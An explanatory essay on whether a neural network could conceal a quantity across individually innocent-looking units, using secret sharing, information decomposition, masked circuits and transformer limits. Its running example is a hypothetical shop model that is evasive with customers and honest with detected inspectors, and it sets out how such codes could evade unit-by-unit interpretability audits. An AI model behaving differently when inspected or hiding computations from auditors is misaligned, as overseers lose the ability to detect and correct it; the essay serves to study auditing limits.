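# Could concealed computation be distributed across units that each look innocent?

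## What is the worry, and what would it mean for a unit to look innocent?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. In much of this work, researchers divide a network into small pieces, write a short description of each, and check the descriptions against what the pieces do. Even if every description were accurate and harmless, the network as a whole might not be harmless. It could use a fact that no description mentions, because the fact is spread over several pieces and appears only when they are read together. Whether training ever produces such a network and whether an inspector could catch one are separate questions.

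### Neurons, features and units

A neural network turns an input, such as a piece of text, into numbers and passes them through a stack of layers, each made of many neurons. A neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by its own weights, adds up the products and puts the sum through a simple function. A common choice, the ReLU, keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero. The function's output is the neuron's activation on that input, and a neuron "fires" when its activation is high. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* points out that this arithmetic is known exactly, but that nobody can tell from it why the network behaves as it does, which makes it "hard to certify that a model is truly safe".

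Training sets the weights automatically, by a method called gradient descent. It starts with random weights, runs the network on examples and measures its errors with a single number, the loss. A program uses calculus to find the direction in which each weight should move to lower the loss slightly, moves them all, and repeats this many times with new examples. Whether a person can understand the resulting neurons doesn't affect the procedure unless someone includes that in the loss.

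A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve in an image or the name of a particular person. In the simplest case, one neuron represents one feature, but often a feature corresponds to a direction, meaning a fixed set of proportions across many neurons. A network can have far more nearly perpendicular directions than neurons, so it can store more features than it has neurons, which is called superposition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to compress five features into two numbers and then restore them. When the features were nearly always present, the networks kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When the features were rare, the networks stored more than two in directions that were not all perpendicular, even though one feature then sometimes produced a weak false signal for another.

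Researchers try to undo superposition with a sparse autoencoder, a small second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a long list. They can then inspect each direction separately. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) count any single number computed from the input as a unit. In this report, a unit is either a neuron or a feature found by a sparse autoencoder.

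### How a unit gets its label

A label is a short description of what makes a unit active, or of what the unit contributes to the output. Language models now write labels in bulk, and *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual procedure. A program runs the network over ten million tokens (words or fragments of words) and records where each feature is active. For each feature, it shows a language model forty passages with the active words marked. One feature's passages included "were forced to retreat" and "want to quickly circle back", and the model proposed a label about prepositions and verbs of directional movement, often a return or a reversal. Another model then tests the label by using it to try to predict which passages in a new batch activate the feature.

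Labelling neurons automatically is cheap. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) labelled all 458,752 neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available language model, for less than five cents each, or about $21,000 in total.

A good label for a neuron has to predict both when it fires and when it doesn't. Oikarinen and colleagues imagine a neuron that fires on pictures of dogs and cats, so the right label is "pets". If a scorer checks only the pictures on which the neuron fires, "animal" gets full marks, because every dog and cat is an animal. If the scorer checks only the pictures the label covers, "dog" gets full marks, because the neuron fires on every dog. Of 18 scoring formulas Oikarinen and colleagues tried, only five reliably penalized labels that were too broad or too narrow.

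*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) separates two claims about a neuron's label that people tend to treat as one. The first is that the neuron fires on all the inputs the label names and on no others. The second is that the rest of the network gets the concept through that neuron, so that changing the neuron changes what the network does with the concept. Most labels cover only the firing. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, a 2023 project that labelled every neuron in GPT-2, gives the example of a neuron that fires on full stops. The neuron might be signalling that a capital letter comes next or counting sentences, and the label would be the same. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found a real case in Llama. One neuron adds the word "John" both for the password cracker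 John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel, but its automated label does not mention John. Labels now predict firing well. Those of Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, distinguished passages on which a neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy.

Certifying a network by checking a complete list of its features would cover dangers that nobody had in mind. An auditor (whoever inspects the network, with full access to its weights and activations) could instead train a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict a chosen quantity from the activations. But a probe finds only what the auditor thought to look for. Elhage and colleagues make this case for a complete list, but add that a network that represents the world will represent unpleasant things in it. The useful claim is therefore usually that features for deception take no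 part in certain computations, rather than that no such features exist.

### What has to be true for the list to mislead

Suppose the auditor has the list and nothing on it is alarming. The network could still use a fact, flag or intermediate result that no label mentions, which we call the hidden quantity. The worry is that all of the following are true at once.

1. Each label is accurate and harmless.
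2. A later part of the network, the reader, combines several units and acts on what they jointly carry.
3. What the reader gets from them affects the network's behaviour.

Whether a unit's label is harmless depends on the question being asked. A unit labelled "text about fraud" is ordinary in a network trained on news. A label is harmless here if it gives no hint of the hidden quantity.

Information spread across neurons is a worry only if a later part of the network uses it, because any large group of neurons contains information that the network never uses. In 2019 Nick Cammarata and Chris Olah found an image network in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. They thought the network was storing the car there for later neurons to recover, and the circuit became a standard illustration of superposition. But when Cammarata looked again in 2026, he concluded in *Neural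 Networks Are Already Clean* that "nothing reads that combination".

Researchers test whether behaviour depends on a unit by ablating it, which means switching it off or replacing its activation with another value, and seeing what changes in the output. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) classes ablation as a causal intervention, whereas a probe detects only correlation. A probe may find the hidden quantity where ablation does not change the network's behaviour, in which case the third condition fails.

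### Four ways to fail, in one small network

A hypothetical network answers emails for a shop. It gives evasive answers about refunds to customers and honest ones to inspectors from a consumer agency. The hidden quantity *H* is 1 if the writer is an inspector and 0 if a customer, and the two are equally common in the auditor's sample. One layer has three neurons, A, B and C, labelled "dates", "thanks" and "order numbers". None of these labels suggests that the network can recognise an inspector.

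Mutual information measures how much a unit gives away. It is the number of bits by which seeing *X* reduces the uncertainty about *H*, averaged over inputs:

*I*(*X*; *H*) = Σ *p*(*x*, *h*) log₂ [ *p*(*x*, *h*) / ( *p*(*x*) *p*(*h*) ) ]

The sum runs over every pair of values. *p*(*x*, *h*) is how often the two occur together, and *p*(*x*) and *p*(*h*) are how often each occurs overall. If *X* and *H* are unrelated, *p*(*x*, *h*) equals *p*(*x*) *p*(*h*), so every logarithm and the total are zero. If *X* always determines *H*, the total is 1 bit, because *H* has two equally likely values here. When the total is zero, no classifier can predict *H* from that unit better than chance, but this holds only for the mix of inputs used to measure these frequencies.

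A unit can look innocent because its label is wrong. Suppose unit C fires at 1 on any email with an order number, and at 0.2 on an inspector's email without one. The strongest activations all come from emails with order numbers, so the labelling model writes "order numbers". If half of all emails contain one, C alone provides half a bit of information about whether an email is from an inspector. It settles the question for emails without an order number and reveals nothing about the others. A labeller who looked at weak activations would notice this. Elhage and colleagues found neurons like C in their toy networks, where one feature accounted for nearly all the largest activations and a mixture of others accounted for weaker ones. Choi and colleagues, who labelled from the strongest activations, say that the behaviour they wanted to explain sometimes depended on weaker ones. Labels can also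 depend on the choice of texts. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment on the language model BERT in which people gave the same direction dramatically different meanings depending on which dataset supplied the examples.

**The feature lies along a direction.** For this wiring, suppose that dates, thanks, order numbers and inspectors are all rare, so that two of them seldom appear in the same email. A clear date sets A to 1 and a vague one ("next week") sets it to ½. B and C respond in the same way to thanks and order numbers. An inspector adds ½ to all three, so a ½ on A, viewed alone, could come from an inspector or a vague date. The reader computes ReLU(A + B + C − 1), which is 0 for a clear date and ½ for an inspector. An email with both a clear date and thanks causes a false alarm, because four features are stored in three neurons. The problem is the auditor's choice of units. A sparse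 autoencoder that found the direction (½, ½, ½) would make it a unit of its own, which the labelling model could then label "inspectors".

**Each unit carries a little information.** Suppose now that all three labels are exactly right, but inspectors write a little differently from customers: 60% of their emails contain a date, against 40% of customers' emails, and the same goes, independently, for thanks and order numbers. Each neuron then carries 0.029 bits of information about whether the sender is an inspector. A reader that follows the majority of the three is right only 65% of the time, but with 101 such neurons it would be right about 98% of the time. Neuroscientists call this sort of joint representation a population code. Anyone who tested neuron A against *H* would find the difference, but someone writing a label doesn't run that test, and a short description would leave out such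 a slight difference. If the rates were 51% and 49%, even an auditor who suspected the truth would need something like ten thousand emails to distinguish the difference in one neuron from chance.

**Each unit carries no information on its own.** Finally, let every inspector's email contain an odd number of the three items and every customer's email an even number, with all the patterns in each group equally common. A then fires on half of the inspectors' emails and half of the customers', and so do B and C. Pairs of neurons don't help either, since all four on-off combinations are equally common in both groups. Mutual information with *H* is zero for each neuron and each pair, but 1 bit for all three together. The reader computes their parity, which is whether an even or odd number of them is on. Cryptographers use the same principle to split a secret into pieces. Ablation may not expose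 this. Switching off C reverses the reader's verdict on every email with an order number and on no others, so the auditor could easily conclude that C deals with order numbers, which matches its label.

Real emails do not fall into such a pattern. A network that used parity would have to write the code itself, using the part of each activation that the label doesn't predict. A label that predicts when a neuron fires may not predict whether it fires at 0.9 or 1.0, and that difference is enough to encode one bit.

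### Where such a code could come from

Ordinary training is one source of units that look innocent. Superposition appeared in the toy networks because it lowered the loss, without anyone asking for concealment. But an ordinary loss doesn't reward a network for keeping single neurons uninformative, so ordinary training would probably produce shared directions and faint traces more readily than exact zeros. The essay *Deep Deceptiveness* makes a related argument that an AI can arrive at deception by recombining generally useful steps of thought, none of which looks deceptive by itself. The argument is about reasoning and doesn't establish anything about neurons.

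Training that punishes a visible signal adds to the pressure. Suppose the shop's developer finds a unit labelled "inspectors" and adds a penalty to the loss whenever it fires. If the task still rewards the network for identifying inspectors, gradient descent can lower the loss by moving *H* to where the penalty does not apply. In *Intentional design*, the interpretability company Goodfire predicts that if the data call for a concept and the developer blocks one direction for it, the model will eventually find another way to express it. Research on "unlearning", which trains a model to lose hazardous knowledge, provides some evidence. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, report that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. However, individual neurons helped them see how, so the knowledge missing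 from the model's answers was still present in its units.

Someone who controls the training or can edit the weights could also plant the code on purpose, without relying on gradient descent to produce it. Sharkey and colleagues note that researchers have already built networks designed to produce misleading pictures of what their parts respond to. Planted behaviour can be much easier to find than that. Shone and Dunlap compared models containing backdoors (behaviours that a particular trigger sets off) with the originals, neuron by neuron, and the comparison helped an auditor find what had changed. But those backdoors were test cases for auditing methods, whereas someone who expected the auditor to read units one at a time would have a reason to choose parity.

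## How can information be absent from every part and present in the whole?

Cryptographers can split one bit between two people so that neither learns anything about it. Call the bit *s*. A dealer tosses a fair coin, writes the result as *a* (0 or 1) and gives *a* to the first person. The second person gets *b* = *s* XOR *a*, which equals *s* if *a* is 0 and the opposite of *s* if *a* is 1. The numbers *a* and *b* are shares of *s*, and anyone who has both recovers it as *a* XOR *b*. If *s* is equally likely to be 0 or 1, there are four cases, each with probability ¼:

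| *s* | *a* | *b* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Someone who sees only that *b* = 0 can narrow the table to the top and bottom rows, and *s* is 0 in one of them and 1 in the other. The same goes for *b* = 1 and for both values of *a*, so one share alone leaves the odds on *s* at 50:50. Someone who was already 90% sure that *s* is 1 would still be 90% sure after seeing one share.

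This works only if the coin is fair. If it came up 0 on 60% of tosses, *a* alone would still reveal nothing about *s*, but *b* would equal *s* 60% of the time. That gives *b* alone 0.029 bits of information about *s*, as much as each of the slightly informative neurons in the shop's network carried.

### Shamir's scheme

In *How to Share a Secret* (1979), Shamir extended the idea to any number of shares and any threshold. He started from a textbook puzzle in which eleven scientists want a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. With ordinary padlocks, they would need 462 locks, and each scientist would carry 252 keys. Shamir's solution uses points on a curve instead. It takes two points to determine a straight line, so a dealer can make the secret the line's height at *x* = 0 and hand out other points on the line.

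With a secret of 5 and a threshold of two, the dealer draws a slope at random, say 3, which gives *f*(*x*) = 5 + 3*x*. All arithmetic is modulo a prime, here 11, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 11. The shares are *f*(1) = 8, *f*(2) = 0 (the remainder of 11), and *f*(3) = 3 (the remainder of 14).

The first two holders can subtract their shares to get the slope, 0 − 8 = −8, which is 3 modulo 11. Going back one step from *x* = 1 to *x* = 0 gives 8 − 3 = 5. The second and third holders also find a slope of 3, and going back two steps from *x* = 2 gives 0 − 6 = −6, which is also 5 modulo 11.

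The first holder has only the number 8. If the secret were 0, the slope would have to be 8. If it were 1, the slope would be 7, and if it were 10, the slope would be 9, since 10 + 9 = 19 leaves a remainder of 8. Each of the eleven possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and the dealer was equally likely to draw any slope, so the share gives the holder no reason to favour one secret over another. The arithmetic has to wrap around because with ordinary whole numbers and slopes from 0 to 10, a share of 8 would rule out every secret above 8.

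For a threshold of *k*, the dealer uses a polynomial of degree *k* − 1 with random coefficients. Any *k* points determine it, while *k* − 1 points fit every possible secret equally well. The dealer can also create more shares than the threshold requires. In the example, any two of the three shares give 5, so one can be lost. A network with spare shares could therefore survive the ablation of a single unit, provided its reader could detect which share was missing and use the others.

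Secrecy here doesn't rest on the sum being hard to do. For any group below the threshold,

*I*(*s*; the group's shares) = 0,

so even unlimited computing power wouldn't help. Cryptographers call a scheme with this property perfect. The authorised groups, those that can recover the secret, don't have to be defined by their size either. Rauh (2017), in *Secret Sharing and Shared Information*, cites a 1987 proof that a perfect scheme exists for any choice of authorised groups, as long as adding a member to an authorised group leaves it authorised. With the coin recipe, for instance, a dealer could give *a* to one person and *b* to two others. The first person is then indispensable, and the other two are interchangeable.

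### Unique, redundant and synergistic information

For most ways of combining two bits, a single input gives some information about the output. Let *X*₁ and *X*₂ be independent fair bits and let *Y* be *X*₁ AND *X*₂, which is 1 only when both are 1. *Y* is 1 a quarter of the time, so its uncertainty is 0.811 bits. If *X*₁ is 0, *Y* must be 0. If *X*₁ is 1, *Y* is equally likely to be 0 or 1, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. Knowing *X*₁ therefore leaves an average uncertainty of 0.5 bits, so *X*₁ alone provides 0.311 of the 0.811 bits, and so does *X*₂. If *Y* is *X*₁ XOR *X*₂ instead, each input alone provides 0 bits out of 1. Apart from functions whose output never changes, XOR and its opposite are the only functions of two fair bits for which neither input alone gives any information about the output.

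The two contributions to AND add up to 0.623 bits, which leaves 0.189 bits that neither input provides alone. Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, proposed a general way of doing such accounts, now known as partial information decomposition. Redundant information (*R*) is available from either source, unique information (*U*₁ or *U*₂) from only one of them, and synergistic information (*Syn*) only from both together. Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026), in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, illustrate the difference with two letters. If both contain the same message, the information is redundant. If one contains an encrypted message and the other explains how to decrypt it, the information is synergistic. With two sources, the terms have to satisfy

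*I*(*Y*; *X*₁) = *R* + *U*₁

*I*(*Y*; *X*₂) = *R* + *U*₂

*I*(*Y*; *X*₁, *X*₂) = *R* + *U*₁ + *U*₂ + *Syn*

For XOR, the left-hand sides are 0, 0 and 1. If no term can be negative, *R*, *U*₁ and *U*₂ must all be 0, so the whole bit is synergy. Williams and Beer also treat the parity of three fair bits as pure synergy.

AND is harder because there are three equations for four unknowns. They imply only that *Syn* = 0.189 + *R*, so the values depend on how redundancy is defined. Griffith and Koch (2011), in *Quantifying synergistic mutual information*, set *R* to zero on the grounds that independent inputs have nothing in common. Williams and Beer take the smallest amount of information that any source provides about each outcome and average it over the outcomes. *Multivariate information measures* (2011) reports that this gives an *R* of 0.311 and a synergy of 0.5 for AND. Harder, Salge and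 Polani (2012), in *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information*, get the same *R* from a different formula and defend it. A 0 on either input makes *Y* 0, so the inputs can provide some of the same information about *Y* even though they are independent.

| Function and choice of *R* | Redundant | Unique to each input | Synergistic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| AND, with *R* = 0 | 0 | 0.311 | 0.189 | 0.811 |
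| AND, with *R* = 0.311 | 0.311 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.811 |

### Why the definitions are still in dispute

Harder and colleagues agreed with Williams and Beer about AND but not about their formula in general. If the target is a copy of two independent fair bits, the formula gives one bit of redundant information, even though each source provides a different bit of the copy.

Rauh used secret sharing as a test case because in a perfect scheme it is clear who knows what. The decomposition passes the test for a single scheme, whose information falls under exactly one term, but it runs into problems when one system contains several secrets. Let *X*₁ and *X*₂ be independent fair bits, let *X*₃ be their XOR, and let the target be all three. Any two of the bits are independent, yet together they determine the third. Separately, the three variables carry 3 bits of information in total, but the system contains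 only 2, so one bit is redundant. None of the three variables contains that redundant bit. Rauh proved that if the decomposition treats pairs of independent secrets in the obvious way, one of its terms must be −1 bit or lower, and a negative amount of correct information is hard to interpret. *Reconsidering unique information* (Rauh, Bertschinger and colleagues, 2014) had already shown that an attractive decomposition for two sources cannot be extended to more sources without negative terms.

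Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 definitions and find no consensus. All 19 satisfy certain basic requirements, including that renaming the target's outcomes changes nothing. No definition that meets these requirements can, for three or more sources, both keep every term non-negative and assign zero redundancy when the target merely copies independent sources. James, Emenheiser and Crutchfield (2018), in *A Perspective on Unique Information*, suggest that the dispute persists because people rely on two incompatible intuitions. One is that the sources jointly produce the target, as the inputs of AND produce its output. The other is that the sources are partial views of a target that already exists, which is a natural way to think of Shamir's shares. Liardi, Blackburne and Mediano (2026), in *An information-geometric formulation of distributed computation*, call the existing decompositions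 "underdetermined" and propose another measure of synergy, based on distances between probability distributions. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, conclude that no definition is best for every purpose and add that the full decomposition is intractable for six or more variables.

This dispute matters little when a quantity is perfectly hidden, because whether a group of units provides zero bits about it depends only on ordinary mutual information, which everyone agrees on. It matters for codes that leak some information, where there is no single answer to how much of the information is synergy.

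Interaction information, an older measure, gives one number for a whole set of variables. With two sources, that number is synergy minus redundancy. With three, Williams and Beer show that it is +1 bit both when the target is the parity of three fair bits and when each source is a copy of the target. An auditor who used it as a shortcut couldn't distinguish a perfectly hidden bit from one written openly in three places.

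### The order of a code

In 1984 the cryptographer Thomas Siegenthaler defined a measure of how many of a function's inputs can be read together without revealing anything about its output. He was studying ciphers that combine several streams of bits into one. If the combined stream correlates with one of the originals, an attacker can work on that original separately. Siegenthaler called a function of independent fair bits correlation-immune of order *m* if its output is statistically independent of every group of *m* inputs. The order of a code is the smallest number of units that must be read together to learn anything about the output, so it is one more than the largest such *m*. It is 1 for AND, 2 for XOR and 3 for the parity of three bits.

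A code can reveal some information before it reveals all of it. Suppose a reader fires when three fair bits are all equal. That happens a quarter of the time whatever the first bit is, so no single bit provides any information. A pair does provide some, because the reader stays off if the two bits differ and has an even chance of firing if they match. Each pair provides 0.311 of the 0.811 bits, the same figures as for AND, and the order is 2 although the full answer takes all three. Only parity and its opposite keep everything hidden until the last of *n* fair bits is known.

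### Accurately labelled units as shares

A share must be statistically independent of the secret, but it can still have a meaning of its own. In Rauh's example, each of *X*₁, *X*₂ and *X*₃ is the XOR of the other two, and their statistics don't show which one is the secret. Two of them could be ordinary facts about a text, with true and complete labels, and still be shares of the third.

Suppose that the shop is in Belgium and gets emails in French and Dutch. Unit A fires on every French email and on nothing else. Unit B fires whenever the delivery address is in Wallonia, the mainly French-speaking south, and all other addresses are in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking north. The hidden quantity *H* is whether the language and the region disagree, or A XOR B, and the network becomes evasive about refunds when they do. In a sample of 1,000 emails, the auditor finds:

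| | Wallonia | Flanders |
|---|---|---|
| French | 450 | 50 |
| Dutch | 50 | 450 |

Ten per cent of the emails in each language are mismatches, and so are ten per cent of those in each region. Knowing whether one unit fired doesn't change the odds of a mismatch, so each unit alone has zero mutual information with *H*, but the two together determine it. The labels "French" and "address in Wallonia" describe exactly when the units fire, so a better labeller couldn't improve them.

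A and B are strongly correlated here, but neither unit alone carries information about their XOR, because each fires on exactly half of the inputs. This makes the two kinds of mismatch (only A on, only B on) equally common, and likewise the two kinds of match (both on, both off), so the mismatch rate is the same whether a given unit is on or off. If the XOR of two on-off units varies across inputs, it can be hidden from both only when each fires on half of them.

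Units whose firing rates are slightly off one half leak a little information. If only 30% of emails are in French and 30% of addresses are in Wallonia, with 5% of emails in each kind of mismatch as before, then 17% of French emails are mismatches but only 7% of Dutch ones, and unit A carries 0.014 bits about *H*. Firing rates far from one half ruin the code. If two independent units each fire on 1% of inputs, they almost never fire together, so their XOR is nearly always on when either of them is. Each unit alone then provides 0.06 of the XOR's 0.14 bits. The on-off patterns of features found by a sparse autoencoder therefore make poor shares, because most of these features are off on most inputs. Neurons that fire about half the time could do better.

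The zero also disappears if an auditor tests the network only on emails with addresses in Wallonia. Unit A then predicts *H* perfectly, because every Dutch email is a mismatch and no French one is.

The example also works because a mismatch is a relation between two facts, whereas "the writer is an inspector" is a single fact. To hide an inspector flag behind honest labels, the network would need two ordinary properties of emails that disagree exactly when an inspector is writing, and there is no reason to expect such a pair to exist. Ready-made shares are therefore plausible when the secret is whether two things the network already represents agree, but for most other secrets the network would still have to develop its own code. Even the mismatch is easier to hide when it is stored than when it is used, because the obvious way to calculate it takes one neuron for French emails to Flanders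 and another for Dutch emails to Wallonia, and an accurate label on either neuron would describe a mismatch.

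## Could a network calculate with a hidden quantity without any one unit revealing it?

In the Belgian shop's network, neurons A ("French") and B ("address in Wallonia") together store the mismatch *H*, but neither reveals it alone. Calculating *H* in the obvious way would need two extra neurons, whose labels would reveal it.

A less obvious way needs only one extra neuron, ReLU(A + B − 1), which fires when A and B are both on. Subtracting twice its activation from A + B gives A XOR B. The neuron's label would be "French emails to Wallonia", which describes some of the shop's most ordinary customers. But it never fires on a mismatch, and when it is off, 18% of emails are mismatches, compared with 10% overall. The neuron therefore carries 0.09 bits of information about *H*. Nobody would guess this from the label, but a statistical test would find it. A longer calculation would create many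 intermediate results like this one, and any of them could leak information about *H*.

Cryptographers have the same problem with chips that handle secret keys. They solve it by doing the whole calculation on shares, without recombining them along the way.

### Calculating with shares

Let *a* and *b* be two secret bits. A separate coin toss splits each one into two shares, so that *a* = *a*₁ XOR *a*₂ and *b* = *b*₁ XOR *b*₂. For example, let *a* = 1, with shares 0 and 1, and *b* = 1, with shares 1 and 0.

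A network can compute XOR on the first shares and the second shares separately. Here *a*₁ XOR *b*₁ = 0 XOR 1 = 1, and *a*₂ XOR *b*₂ = 1 XOR 0 = 1. These two results are shares of 0, which is the correct XOR of the secrets 1 and 1, and no step uses both shares of the same secret. NOT is simpler, because flipping one share flips the secret.

AND is harder. For bits it is the same as multiplication, and multiplying out gives four products:

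*a* AND *b* = *a*₁*b*₁ XOR *a*₁*b*₂ XOR *a*₂*b*₁ XOR *a*₂*b*₂

In the example, the four products are 0, 0, 1 and 0, so the answer is 1. No single product reveals anything about *a* or *b*, since each is 1 a quarter of the time whatever *a* and *b* are. But information can leak when the circuit combines the products into two new shares. Combining the first two, *a*₁*b*₁ XOR *a*₁*b*₂, gives *a*₁ AND *b*, which can be 1 only if *b* is 1.

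The remedy is a fresh random bit *r*, which goes into both new shares and cancels when they meet:

| Step | if *r* = 0 | if *r* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| *c*₁ = *a*₁*b*₁ XOR *r* | 0 | 1 |
| *u* = *r* XOR *a*₁*b*₂ | 0 | 1 |
| *v* = *u* XOR *a*₂*b*₁ | 1 | 0 |
| *c*₂ = *v* XOR *a*₂*b*₂ | 1 | 0 |
| Check: *c*₁ XOR *c*₂ | 1 | 1 |

Seen alone, each value above the last row is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The order of the steps also matters. A circuit that calculated *a*₁*b*₂ XOR *a*₂*b*₁ first and added *r* afterwards would give the same answer, but the intermediate value would always be 0 when *a* and *b* are both 0, and would otherwise be 1 half the time. Leaving out fresh randomness between two steps is just as risky. *Prime-Field PINI* (2026) proves that, for arithmetic used in post-quantum encryption, the value passed between the steps can then leak up to one bit each time an attacker observes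 it.

### Private circuits

In 2003, Ishai, Sahai and Wagner turned this recipe into a general theorem in *Private Circuits*. The theorem covers circuits of simple gates joined by one-bit wires, and an attacker who can read any *t* wires. Their procedure rewrites any such circuit so that those *t* wires reveal nothing about its inputs. If the original has *n* gates and its longest chain of gates has length *d*, the new circuit has on the order of *nt*² gates and a longest chain on the order of *d* log *t*.

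The procedure splits every bit into 2*t* + 1 shares. Each AND then takes (2*t* + 1)² products and *t*(2*t* + 1) random bits. That is 9 products and 3 random bits for *t* = 1, and 441 products and 210 random bits for *t* = 10. Every AND in the circuit can reuse the same random bits. *Small Private Circuits* (Bläser, Coron and Pospelov, 2011) later reduced the growth from *t*² to *t* log⁴ *t*.

The proof is a counting argument. Each wire inside an AND involves at most two of the 2*t* + 1 share positions, so *t* wires involve at most 2*t* of them. At least one share of each secret is therefore missing, and without it the others are random bits. Someone who knew nothing about the inputs could produce everything the attacker sees by tossing coins.

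Two restrictions on the theorem matter for neural networks. The components that split the inputs and recombine the outputs must be out of the attacker's reach, unless the inputs and outputs are public anyway. And *t* has to be limited, because, as Ishai and colleagues point out, hiding a calculation from someone who sees every wire is impossible in general. An auditor with full access to a network sees every wire, so the theorem only rules out success by reading a few at a time. Labelling units individually corresponds to *t* = 1.

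Reading more wires isn't always enough, either, if the attacker combines them too simply. *Leakage-Resilient Computation via Matrix Refreshing* (2026) describes circuits by Ishai and Song that resist an attacker who learns the parity of wires from anywhere in the circuit. The attacker learns no more than they could from a parity of the inputs and outputs.

### Masking in working chips

Engineers call this technique masking. A chip's power consumption depends slightly on the values it is processing, so an attacker can guess part of a key, predict the resulting power consumption and check it against measurements. If the chip handles only shares, single measurements no longer correlate with the key.

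OpenTitan, an open-source security chip, uses masking. According to Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026), it is now in Chromebooks on sale to the public. OpenTitan's *Theory of Operation* describes its unit for AES, a standard encryption method. The key arrives in two shares, pseudo-random bits mask the data, and the chip recombines the result only outside the cipher core. This "first-order" masking defeats attacks on one point at a time, so the code has order 2. With 128-bit keys, encrypting 16 bytes takes 56 clock cycles instead of 12. The unit occupies the area of at least 112,000 simple gates, against 12,000 to 22,000 for a more basic version without masking.

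Masking that is correct on paper can still leak on a chip. *Masking* (Nagpal, 2023), a set of lecture slides, gives the example of a register that holds one share and then the other. The power needed to overwrite it depends on which bits change, which is the XOR of the two shares. Compilers, which translate a programmer's code into machine instructions, can also destroy the protection, because they may reorder or replace steps as long as the result stays the same. A test of the output would not catch this. Gradient descent could make similar changes. An ordinary loss would be the same for the safe and leaky orders of steps in the masked AND, so masking that appeared during training might not last.

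### What a transformer has and lacks

A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, passes text through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention moves information between positions in the text, and neurons then process it. One run through the stack is called a forward pass, and it ends in a score for every possible next token. Ishai and colleagues wrote about hardware, so applying their construction to a transformer is an inference, and the neuron counts below are estimates based on that construction.

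Neurons can implement the gates needed to calculate with shares. In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) trained small networks on logical formulas and found groups of neurons calculating ANDs with a version of ReLU(*x* + *y* − 1). Those networks weren't hiding anything, since each neuron in a group calculated the same AND. But neurons of the same kind could multiply shares, and a pair of neurons can calculate each XOR. The two-share AND would then take 12 neurons in four successive layers, compared with one neuron for an unprotected AND. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, so it could fit at most eight two-share ANDs in succession, although thousands could run side by side.

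Depth is therefore a real limit. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) restates a proof that a forward pass corresponds to a circuit whose depth doesn't grow with the length of the input. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, calculated that the largest Gemma 3 model can do at most 11,662 elementary operations in sequence before it has to produce a token, which people can read. Recombining shares needs much less depth. Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026), in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, proved that one layer cannot compute the parity of a text of arbitrary length, and that four layers can under realistic assumptions. A few layers would therefore be enough to recombine even shares scattered over many words.

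Superposition would not greatly reduce the number of neurons needed. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes Adler and Shavit's result for rarely active features. Storing *d* of them takes a number of dimensions proportional to log *d*, but calculating *d* different ANDs takes roughly √*d* neurons, or about a thousand for a million ANDs. Shares are active half the time, so superposition probably wouldn't reduce their neuron count even that much.

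A forward pass has no randomness of its own. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from Thinking Machines, explains that running it on exactly the same inputs gives the same result. Randomness normally comes in afterwards, when a program draws the next token according to the scores. Ishai and colleagues show that a chip doesn't need a steady supply of random bits if it starts from a random seed and updates the seed on every run. But a transformer's weights don't change between runs, so a seed stored in them would produce the same masks every time, and a constant mask hides nothing. OpenTitan's developers use this fact for testing, where Vogel, in *[aes] Add parameter to allow forcing all-zero masks during SCA analysis*, added a setting that effectively turns masking off by fixing the masks at zero.

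A network could take its masks from the input instead. For example, it could use whether an order number is odd, which has nothing to do with who is writing. A mask has to be on for half of all inputs, but a network could get close to that by combining features that aren't. A feature that is on 60% of the time leaks 0.029 bits when used as a mask, like the biased coin. The XOR of three such features, if they are independent, is on 50.4% of the time and leaks less than 0.0001 bits. In a long answer, the tokens the program has already drawn could also be masks, because they were chosen partly at random and become part of the next input.

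However, input features are a weaker source than real coin tosses because the auditor controls the input. Suppose the auditor runs the same email twice, changing only the sender from a customer to an inspector. If the mask comes from the order number, it stays the same, so a share that looked random across thousands of emails flips whenever the sender changes. A mask that depended on the whole text might change too, which would spoil the comparison.

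A network also can't recognise an inspector first and then split the answer into shares, because the neuron that recognised the inspector would already have revealed the answer. It would have to mask plain facts about the email, such as which words occur in it, and do all the recognition on shares. In hardware, Ishai and colleagues could put the splitting out of the attacker's reach, but a transformer has nowhere out of reach to do it.

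### Does the reader have to unmask?

If *H* changes what the network does, the shares must be combined somewhere before the output. In one common case, where *H* raises or lowers a token's average score, some unit must then reveal *H*, and an auditor who checked every unit near the output would find it. Leaving aside a rescaling step, each token's score is a weighted sum of the last activations. If every unit behaved the same way whether *H* was 0 or 1, each would have the same average in both cases, and so would any weighted sum of them. Therefore, if the average score differs, at least one unit that feeds it must carry some information about *H*.

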